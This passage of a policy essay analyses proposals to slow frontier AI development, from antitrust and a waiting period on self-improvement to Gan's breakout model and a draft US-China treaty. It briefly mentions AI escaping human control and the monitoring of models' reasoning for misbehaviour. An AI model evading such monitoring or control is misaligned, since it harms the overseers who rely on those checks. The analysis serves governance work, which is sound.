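- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend. One company's failed test would still hold back another company's products, however.

Commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties make a pause credible. A plaintiff would also use them to prove that an unlawful agreement exists.

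Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act rests on the judgement that competition is good for the public. Frontier AI may be different, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never dealt with the companies. But a company that relied on this distinction would risk years of litigation and triple damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to.

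The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are reviewing their guidance on cooperation between competitors, and could explain when they would apply the rule of reason to a safety pause. That would help, but states and private plaintiffs could still sue. Congress could prevent those suits by passing an exemption, which would need to cover the commitments to stop, notify and submit to checks, and leave the law on price and customer agreements unchanged. Felstead thinks it would be cleaner still for Congress to require developers to stop at defined capability thresholds, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring.

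### Amodei's five principles for a law

A statute would do more than remove the antitrust problem. It would also bind companies that never wanted to slow down, and its penalties could make racing unprofitable, as the fine does in the prisoner's dilemma. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay in which he announced the training delay, proposed five elements for such a law. Diario TI reports that it would apply only to frontier companies:

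- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security when it begins to train the model and when it begins to use it internally, as well as at release. It would also report serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
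- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would give outside assessors continuing access like an employee's.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one.
- **Pacing.** A company could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds unless its safety measures had improved to match. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, for which Amodei gives no figures. He prefers this to a cap on compute.

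The power to block training runs would take American law well beyond disclosure and close to licensing. How much it would slow developers depends on the regulator. In his reply to the essay, Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts that the first two have "teeth". A company could write a risk report that technically complies with the law but reveals little. He notes that Anthropic wrote a safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 that is separate from its own policy. The largest developers already test their models, so a testing requirement changes little unless officials are willing to act on a bad result.

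A more basic problem with the thresholds is measurement. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier (Schneider, Lambert and Sun, *ModelTalk*). An agency that cannot tell how capable a model is will struggle to defend a decision to block it. Lambert still prefers the idea of pacing to a pause.

### How the waiting period would work

The waiting period is the most concrete of the five proposals. It is meant to interrupt the loop in which each new model immediately speeds up work on its successor:

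1. A company finishes training a model that is much more capable than its existing ones.
2. For the next 60 to 90 days, it may not use this model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. It may use it for safety work.
3. Meanwhile, staff study the new model, and capabilities research continues with the older ones.
4. The responsible agency can extend the wait.
5. When the wait ends, the company may put the model to work on its successor. If the successor is again much more capable, another wait begins.

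Amodei compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself.

A 60-day wait sets research back by less than 60 days, because researchers can still use the older models. Suppose the new model would let them work 25% faster than the old one. In 60 days with the old model, they do work that would have taken 48 days with the new one, so they lose 12 days. If the new model would double their speed, they lose 30. The losses add up over successive models, and they grow if each model brings a larger speedup than the last. The rule would therefore hold developers back most when self-improvement was accelerating fastest.

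Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both are much longer than the two or three days from the training delay, but well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. The exact numbers depend on the model's forecasts, which nobody can yet check against events.

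Companies could also find ways around the rule. Tech Trenches points out that under the 14-day version, Anthropic itself decides what counts as capabilities research and what counts as exempt safety work. The two are hard to separate, since a better method for finding a model's mistakes can also make the next model stronger. A company might also advance in small steps so that no single model counted as much more capable. Assessors inside the company could catch some of this, but they would need a workable definition to check against.

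### OpenAI's proposed limit

A week before Amodei's second essay, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a limit that none would cross until they could monitor AI better. He wants to define the limit partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that Altman backed him.

OpenAI's figure, log-perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen in training. A tester takes the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) before seeing it, then averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities. A perfect predictor would score 0. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37%, and 0.76 to 47%.

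Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. OpenAI's models began to solve long-standing mathematics problems at around 0.76. Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. According to Exame, this range is a forecast, not his proposed limit. Developers might be allowed to pass the limit after reaching certain milestones, such as finding an alternative to reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

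This measure improves on compute because it reflects gains from better training methods. But it covers only pre-training, and developers now use much of their computing for post-training. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress between them. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Microsoft's published score of 0.819 can be compared with OpenAI's only because Microsoft used OpenAI's test and divided text the same way.

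For these reasons, Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measures. So far he has no agreement with other companies. In such an agreement, competitors would promise one another not to build better products, which is the kind of promise Felstead warns about. A law could set the same limit without that risk.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented on 23 September would go much further. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had rules and a review process in place. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

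Under Senator Sanders's bill to ban superintelligent AI, people who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as forced dissolution. Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind.

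In the bill's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence more broadly than the word suggests. The definition covers any AI that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Zhao wrote in his comment on the July statement that the leading companies were already very close to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. If he is right, the ban could soon apply to the companies' next models, or even to some they already have. Officials would have to decide what counts as matching human performance, and prison sentences and the survival of companies would depend on their decision.

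Amodei and Sanders disagree mainly about whether companies can build such systems safely. Amodei thinks they can, with enough time and care, and calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Casar replied to the November essay by saying that AI too powerful for humans to control must be banned. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe development was impossible. Mowshowitz says the essay doesn't explain how the company would recognise this in time.

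### "But China"

All these proposals face the same objection, often shortened to "but China". It can be set out in four steps:

1. American developers hurry partly because they fear losing to one another. A law that binds them all removes this reason.
2. American law does not bind Chinese developers, who can continue at full speed.
3. Once they draw level, the United States must lift its restrictions or lose the lead.
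4. The law therefore buys at most as much time as the American lead, unless the United States can lengthen that lead.

A substantial benefit of a national law is that American companies could base their precautions on their lead over Chinese companies rather than their smaller lead over each other. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leading team can take more precautions the further ahead it is. An American company may lead its closest American rival by only a few weeks or months, while most estimates put the best Chinese models six to nine months behind the best American ones.

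However, Chinese developers close part of the gap with American ones through distillation, so they would have less to copy if American progress slowed. The waiting period might not have this benefit if companies could still sell a model during the wait, because Chinese developers could then learn from a model that its maker was not yet allowed to use for research.

The third step assumes that losing the lead is worse than continuing to race. A government that feared catastrophe more than defeat might keep its restrictions anyway, as some states do in the model by Roussel and colleagues. Mowshowitz adds that catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, so China might catch up without getting far ahead.

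How much a law would shorten the American lead over China depends on the rule. Astral Codex Ten has argued that safety rules cost so little that they hardly affect the race, while chip exports affect it a great deal. Rough arithmetic supports this for disclosure laws. The Institute for Progress estimates that the sixteenfold American advantage in compute is worth thirteen months. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about three months if all are worth the same. A rule that reduced American developers' compute by 1% would then shorten the lead by a day or two, while chip sales that doubled China's compute would shorten it by about three months.

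The argument does not apply to rules meant to cause delay. If Gould and Bostock are right, a 60-day waiting period would take four months, roughly half of the current lead. A full pause would use up the lead day by day.

Amodei therefore also wants to lengthen America's lead over China. He supports tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, limits on China's remote use of data centres, and measures against model theft and unauthorised copying. According to Mowshowitz, he backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills for this purpose. The measures would have to work very well, because Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, Freedom Bunker reports. The one or two years he hopes to gain would exceed that lead even if the United States used all of it for safety.

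Lifland thinks even two years would be too short. He expects that making superintelligence safe with high confidence would take many years of slower development, far longer than any lead the United States could build. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Ilya Sutskever, head of the company Safe Superintelligence, wrote in his comment on the July statement that pacing "works only if it is done internationally". On this view, a national law is useful mainly for gaining time to reach an international agreement.

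### The Trump administration and the next Congress

President Trump rejected a slowdown soon after Amodei's September essay, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. On 29 September he presented the White House accord, which calls for internal controls, outside audits and a board committee to supervise them, but does not limit the speed of development. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", though nobody can enforce it in court.

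According to the accord's text, quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, it "may make sense" to turn the commitments into laws or regulations over time. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes that Trump has also announced plans for an AI Force and an AI czar to lead federal policy. Neither the accord's wording nor these plans commit him to slowing anyone down.

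Congress may be more willing. Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 midterm elections and take control in January 2027. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. But a bill still needs Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. The Sanders-Casar bill is very unlikely to get either. A law on audits and incident reports has better prospects, since it would build on promises the companies have already made at the White House.

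Any such law will reopen the dispute over preemption, that is, whether federal law should stop states from making their own rules on the same subject. In 2025, Republicans tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years without passing federal rules in their place. Amodei called this "too blunt" at the time (CNA, *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*). He now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they comply with the law.

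The Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, describes it as a federal version of the California and New York laws, with an added power to order emergency shutdowns and a licensing scheme for the very largest companies. In exchange, states would permanently lose the power to regulate in this area. A single under secretary in the Commerce Department, appointed by the commerce secretary, would enforce the law. If that official chose not to, no state could step in.

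## What an agreement between rival states needs in order to hold

Slowing American and Chinese developers together would require an agreement between the two governments, and no court or police force has the authority to enforce one. The agreement would hold only as long as each government preferred keeping it to breaking it. Each must therefore be better off under the agreement than in a race. If one side cheats, the other must find out while it can still respond, and its response must leave the cheater worse off than if it had complied.

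The main danger is breakout, which means leaving an agreement, secretly or openly, to gain a lead before others can respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models how long a country has to respond to a secret breakout and finds that this time shrinks during a pause, even if both sides obey the agreement.

### How a follower catches up with a paused leader

Gan's model has a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The leader has just automated the engineering side of AI research. At full speed, it would need another 18 months to build AI that outperforms human scientists in every field.

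The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning what the leader has already worked out. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows.

Suppose the leader is 100 units ahead and the follower advances 16.7 units a month, just enough to stay six months behind. Diffusion provides 13.3 of those units and the follower's own research provides 3.4. If the leader now stops, the follower needs about 12 months to catch up, twice the original six-month lead, because diffusion slows as the gap narrows. When half the gap is left, diffusion provides only 6.6 units a month, and the follower's total speed has dropped to 10. It closes the first half of the gap in just under four months and needs about eight for the second.

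Suppose the leader stops when it is a distance *G* ahead. Each month, the follower's own research covers a distance *a*, and diffusion closes a share δ of the remaining gap. The follower then catches up after ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)/δ months. The leader can pause for longer when the follower depends more on diffusion.

Nobody has measured how much China depends on diffusion. Gan calculated from the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time in a scenario by the AI Futures Project that diffusion must supply about 81% of the follower's initial progress. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months or less.

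A leader can also slow down without stopping. It stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's example, matching that pace takes less than 1% of the leader's compute, compared with 50% at full speed. But the gap still narrows, which leaves the leader less time to respond if the follower speeds up.

If one country slows down alone, it can make the world less safe. In Gan's scenario, a full-speed race between the two countries carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The chance rises to 97% if only the leader adopts a ceiling on monthly risk, and to 87% if only the leader has to do its research with a model several months old, a rule much like Amodei's waiting period. Both rules slow the leader mainly towards the end of the race, when its systems are most capable. The follower can then catch up, with equally dangerous systems and less safety research.

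A complete 12-month pause by the leader results in a much lower risk, 29%, provided it continues its safety research. If both countries pause for 12 months, the risk is only slightly lower, at 27%. The advantage of an agreement is that the pause can last longer, which reduces the risk to 7% with a 24-month pause and 2.3% with a 36-month pause.

These percentages depend on the strong assumption that the first country to finish somehow also ends the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, a 24-month joint pause still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe, because the second country goes on to build the same systems with less safety knowledge.

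### When monitoring is worth its cost

Gan then asks whether both governments would choose a joint pause. In the example, each country values survival at 1 and sole control of the most advanced AI at 4. They share control equally if both pause or both advance. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

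If both pause, each country therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The same arithmetic gives the other payoffs, with the leader's first:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise to pause is worth nothing without monitoring. If monitoring reveals a secret advance in time, the other country restarts its own programme, and the cheating country gets a payoff of 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%, because its expected payoff (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2) then falls to roughly 2.5, the payoff from keeping the agreement.

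The threat to restart also has to be believable. It is believable here because a country that discovers cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 by restarting and only 0.6 by waiting.

Finally, both countries have to be willing to pay for the monitoring. Each gets 2.5 with the agreement and 1.0 without it, so each will refuse any monitoring that costs it more than 1.5.

A 32% chance of discovery is enough to deter a government that calculates as the model assumes, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Cutting a cheater's chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which in this example would cost far more than either country gains from the agreement. A cautious government might therefore reject a treaty that passes Gan's test.

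### Why cooperation ends at month 18.9

The longer a secret programme runs, the more likely monitoring is to find it. If discoveries come at random at an average rate of *m* per month, the chance of at least one in *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). This chance reaches 32% when *mw* = 0.383, so a country with half the time to respond needs twice the rate of discovery for the same chance.

The longer a pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats can catch up, because companies keep installing chips during the pause, if only to serve customers. In the model, compute doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. A follower that starts cheating on the first day needs 12 months to catch up. If it starts two years later, it needs less than six months, even though the gap between the countries' AI systems is the same.

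Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 for an average rate of one discovery per month. The table shows what each country has to pay and what it has left:

| Month of the pause | Months to respond | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

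Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so at month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for monitoring. They will spend at most 1.5 on monitoring, which produces one discovery every 18 months on average. At that rate they need 6.9 months to respond, and the time available falls below this at month 18.9.

The date depends on the assumptions that the planned pause lasts 36 months, that monitoring never raises a false alarm, and that a country that discovers cheating restarts at once. It also depends on the assumptions that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats, and that a follower that passes the paused leader wins the strategic prize, even if the leader could later overtake it again.

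Gan tests many variations:

| Change to the example | Cooperation lasts until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The follower's time to respond shrinks too | Month 12.4 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
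| The follower has as much compute as the leader and does all its own research | Never starts |

Closely matched rivals find it hardest to keep an agreement, because neither has much time to respond if the other breaks it. A government that wants an agreement therefore has some reason to seek it while one side is still clearly ahead.

An agreement can fail because racing is too dangerous or because it is not dangerous enough. When Gan puts the scenario's own figures into the game, racing carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, so a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to race becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made racing safer, and the agreement then holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk from racing is 28%, the countries gain so little from restraint that the agreement fails almost immediately.

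The assumption about the strategic prize is also open to doubt. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still finishes first. A secret lead would therefore be worthwhile only if it were useful while it lasted, for example in a military crisis.

The mechanism behind the month 18.9 result applies more generally, though the date itself is not a forecast for any real treaty. A country can keep the same visible lead and still lose the time it needs to respond, so a treaty that freezes AI capabilities while compute grows gets weaker every month. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, which would need either much cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes or some limit on the growth of compute.

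### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes such a limit in a full treaty text and proposes a halt that could last for decades. It was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction.

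The United States and China would sign the agreement first and form an Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. A technical body under the council would run the agreement from day to day. Other countries would join over time, and a few might get seats on the council. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by these two countries alone might gain a couple of years.

The treaty would restrict training, chips and research:

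- **Training.** Countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Further training of existing models could use at most 10²³ operations.
- **Chips.** Within 120 days, countries would move every group of chips more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100s, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, into declared and monitored facilities. The council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.
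- **Research.** Countries would ban or supervise research into better training methods for general AI, more efficient AI chips, and ways of training outside monitored facilities. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

People could keep using existing AI systems, but the training limit is very strict. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 used about 20 times as much compute as the limit allows, and Grok 3 about 350 times as much. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods let developers do more with the same compute. The compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. Without a research ban, monitoring would have to extend to ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually to home computers.

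The limit on chip production directly addresses the problem in Gan's model. If compute stopped growing, it would no longer shorten the time a cheating country needs to catch up. But the research ban may have a drawback, because a country that had broken up its research teams would need time to restart. In Gan's example, a two-month delay makes cooperation end eight months earlier.

Countries outside the treaty could not normally buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, though they could rent monitored chips in member countries. This would give them a reason to join, since members could own chips and make them under supervision. If any country, member or not, worked towards superintelligence, the others would begin with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Members would promise not to retaliate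 against such attacks, and the council would review whether each was necessary and proportionate.

These threats might deter a small country, but they are much less believable against the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons. If one of them broke the agreement, the other would more likely restart its own programme, as in Gan's model.

Under the council's voting rule, both countries must consent to an inspection of a suspected secret site, so either could block one on its own territory. Each would then have to rely on its intelligence services and on the permanent monitoring of declared sites. How well these methods work and how much they intrude are separate questions.

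Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and that the United States would lose its lead in AI under it. They suggest starting with small steps, such as sharing information. For the treaty to meet the condition that each side gains, both governments must believe that superintelligence would probably be a disaster for whoever builds it.

### When an agreement should end, and who may end it

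Governments will hesitate to sign a halt they cannot leave, but an agreement that is easy to leave gives little protection. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined how earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer handled this. None set out conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly explain how a dissatisfied country can leave.

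Finke assumes a compute limit, signed by China and the members of NATO, that the parties raise in steps as AI becomes safer. The question is what should trigger each step:

- **A fixed date** is easy to check but says nothing about safety. Developers who expect the limit to lapse can also spend the last years preparing to sprint.
- **A period without AI accidents** is only weak evidence that more powerful AI would be safe. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose.
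- **A judgement by experts** could track the danger best. But governments may weigh the risks differently from the experts, and may not accept being overruled.
- **A joint international AI project** would remove much of the pressure to race. It would require an unusual degree of cooperation, and a country whose participation was compulsory could keep the limits in force by staying out.

Since nobody can yet define "safe enough", Finke recommends limits that would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the limits by two years or end them.

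The Vienna Convention of 1985 on the ozone layer took a similar approach, committing countries to research before they knew which restrictions they needed. Finke instead puts restrictions in place during the research, because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer.

A single country could also withdraw with four months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its interests. This provision is meant for cases such as an outsider suddenly acquiring enough chips to compete. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took around four months, so a member would be free to respond at about the time the outsider was ready to train.

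Similar clauses have a mixed record, because each country judges for itself what counts as extraordinary. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, arguing that it needed defences against terrorists and rogue states. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other members still dispute its right to do so. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI.

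Leaving out a withdrawal clause might achieve little, since a powerful country can break a treaty whether or not the text allows it to leave. Formal notice at least gives the other countries time to prepare to restart AI development too, which makes open withdrawal less dangerous than secretly breaking the treaty.

The five-year term is much longer than the 19 months that cooperation lasts in Gan's example. The parties would need to limit the growth of compute from the start, or review the monitoring much more often than every five years. In Gan's model, a known end date does reduce the gain from cheating in the last few months of a pause, because a party that cheats no longer has time to catch up before everyone restarts.

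### The Baruch Plan and nuclear safeguards

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activities, starting with the mines, and would send inspectors everywhere. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

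The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

From the Soviet point of view, the plan met none of the three conditions. It would have stopped the Soviet programme while the Americans kept their knowledge and, for a time, their weapons, so the Soviet Union stood to gain much less than the United States. Detection would have required foreigners to travel freely through the Soviet Union, one of the world's most secretive countries. A majority friendly to the United States would have decided on the punishments.

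In Gan's model, unequal gains give the follower less reason to cooperate. If the leader expects 60% of the control over advanced AI instead of half, the agreement lasts less than three months. A freeze that preserves an American lead could look to China much as the Baruch Plan looked to the Soviet Union. Scher and colleagues' proposal gives China a veto, which avoids one of the Baruch Plan's problems but weakens enforcement.

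AI today differs from the atomic bomb in 1946 in two ways that should make agreement easier. China already has frontier developers within months of the American ones, so it has far more to offer in a bargain than the Soviet Union had. An AI system that escaped control would also endanger the country that built it, whereas a bomb mainly endangers the enemy. But because the two countries are so close in capability, each has less time to respond if the other cheats, which makes an agreement harder to keep.

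The International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections, known as safeguards, have done better. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The treaty has about 190 members, and the agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities. Scher and colleagues note that the treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been.

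The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has also had failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Iraq joined but was able to hide a weapons programme until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, because inspectors concentrated on the sites it had declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency responded in 1997 with a protocol that lets inspectors look for undeclared material.

Detection worked in North Korea, but the response failed. Foreign intelligence pointed to undeclared plutonium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded a special inspection. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, reversed that decision, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other countries had 13 years between the first announcement and the test to find an effective response, compared with 12 months at most in Gan's example.

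An AI treaty would have to restrain the two strongest AI powers first, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five powers keep their nuclear weapons and mostly restrains weaker states. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow did restrain the two strongest nuclear powers, but they left both sides with thousands of warheads, so a little cheating could not have decided a war.

AI inspectors also have to count different things than nuclear inspectors do. A nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make. AI chips are the nearest equivalent, and their supply chain is similarly narrow. One company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. But states cannot recall trained models that developers have already published, even by treaty.

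The world has lived with several failures of the nuclear treaty. Scher and colleagues think the world could not survive even one uncontrolled superintelligence, so they propose threatening outsiders with force. If they are right, a system as good as nuclear safeguards would not be enough, but a partial success like that of the nuclear treaty would be worth having if the danger is smaller or more gradual.

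### The diplomatic record of 2026

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met three times between May and November 2026. They have agreed to talk about AI risks but have not agreed on any limit on AI development.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and set up joint boards on trade and investment. At their September summit in Washington, they created a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and agreed to establish a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The name refers to AI in general, which Trump calls "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and that analysts saw value in the working groups despite no major breakthrough.

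Two months later, the United States and China had agreed in principle to "explore" a channel for notifying each other about serious incidents, but still had not decided its scope or how it would operate, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI risks and keep the technology under human control (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself (quoted in Rediff's *Humans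 Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). This would restrict how armies use AI but not how fast companies develop it.

Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when negotiations would begin or how the rules would apply. The announcement was still a change for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China win.

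Trump still opposes global rules for AI. In Shenzhen he said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle the technology (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Xi has taken the opposite position since at least 2025, when he promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that could set international rules (Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*). Earlier that year, at the Paris AI summit in February, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement calling for safe and inclusive AI, but the United States and Britain did not.

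Trump's position doesn't rule out the approach of Scher and colleagues, whose treaty also begins with the United States and China. But his position would have to change before the two countries could bring in the rest of the world.

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres. China threatened countermeasures. In Gan's model, such controls give a leader only slightly more time to respond. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds little more than a month to the original 12, and halving diffusion adds about three months. Chip controls also make it harder to persuade Beijing that an agreement would serve both sides.

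An incident channel can help with the second condition by showing each government that the other will report bad news. It does not replace monitoring, because a country planning to cheat would not report itself. Neither side has yet promised a limit that the other could check.

Trump and Xi may take the talks further at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News in early December that Xi would attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The United States had cut back the summit's agenda by the summer, and Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* that Washington saw the event largely as a setting for the two leaders to meet. As of 5 December, neither government had published a text of the joint guardrails.

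## Checking compliance, and how intrusive the checks must be

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would depend on verification, the methods each side uses to check that the other is complying. Inspectors would have to learn where the AI chips are, what they are computing, and what researchers are working on. Chips are physical objects, so inspectors can count them. Finding out what they compute requires access to data centres and sometimes to company secrets, and finding out what researchers are doing requires watching people.

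Governments do very little to check compliance today. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves.

A treaty between rivals would need much more checking. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) survey the methods that the United States and China could use on each other, assuming that either might spend billions of dollars on evasion. They think governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement, but most of the technical tools need years of development. Physical access can often replace missing technology, since an inspector in a data centre does not need a chip that reports its location. A treaty signed soon would therefore need more intrusive inspections than one signed after the tools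 were ready.

### Registers and sales records

A chip register records who owns each AI chip and where it is. Owners declare their chips and report every sale, and inspectors compare the declarations with manufacturers' records. A register reveals how much compute each company has, which is commercially sensitive, but not what the company does with it.

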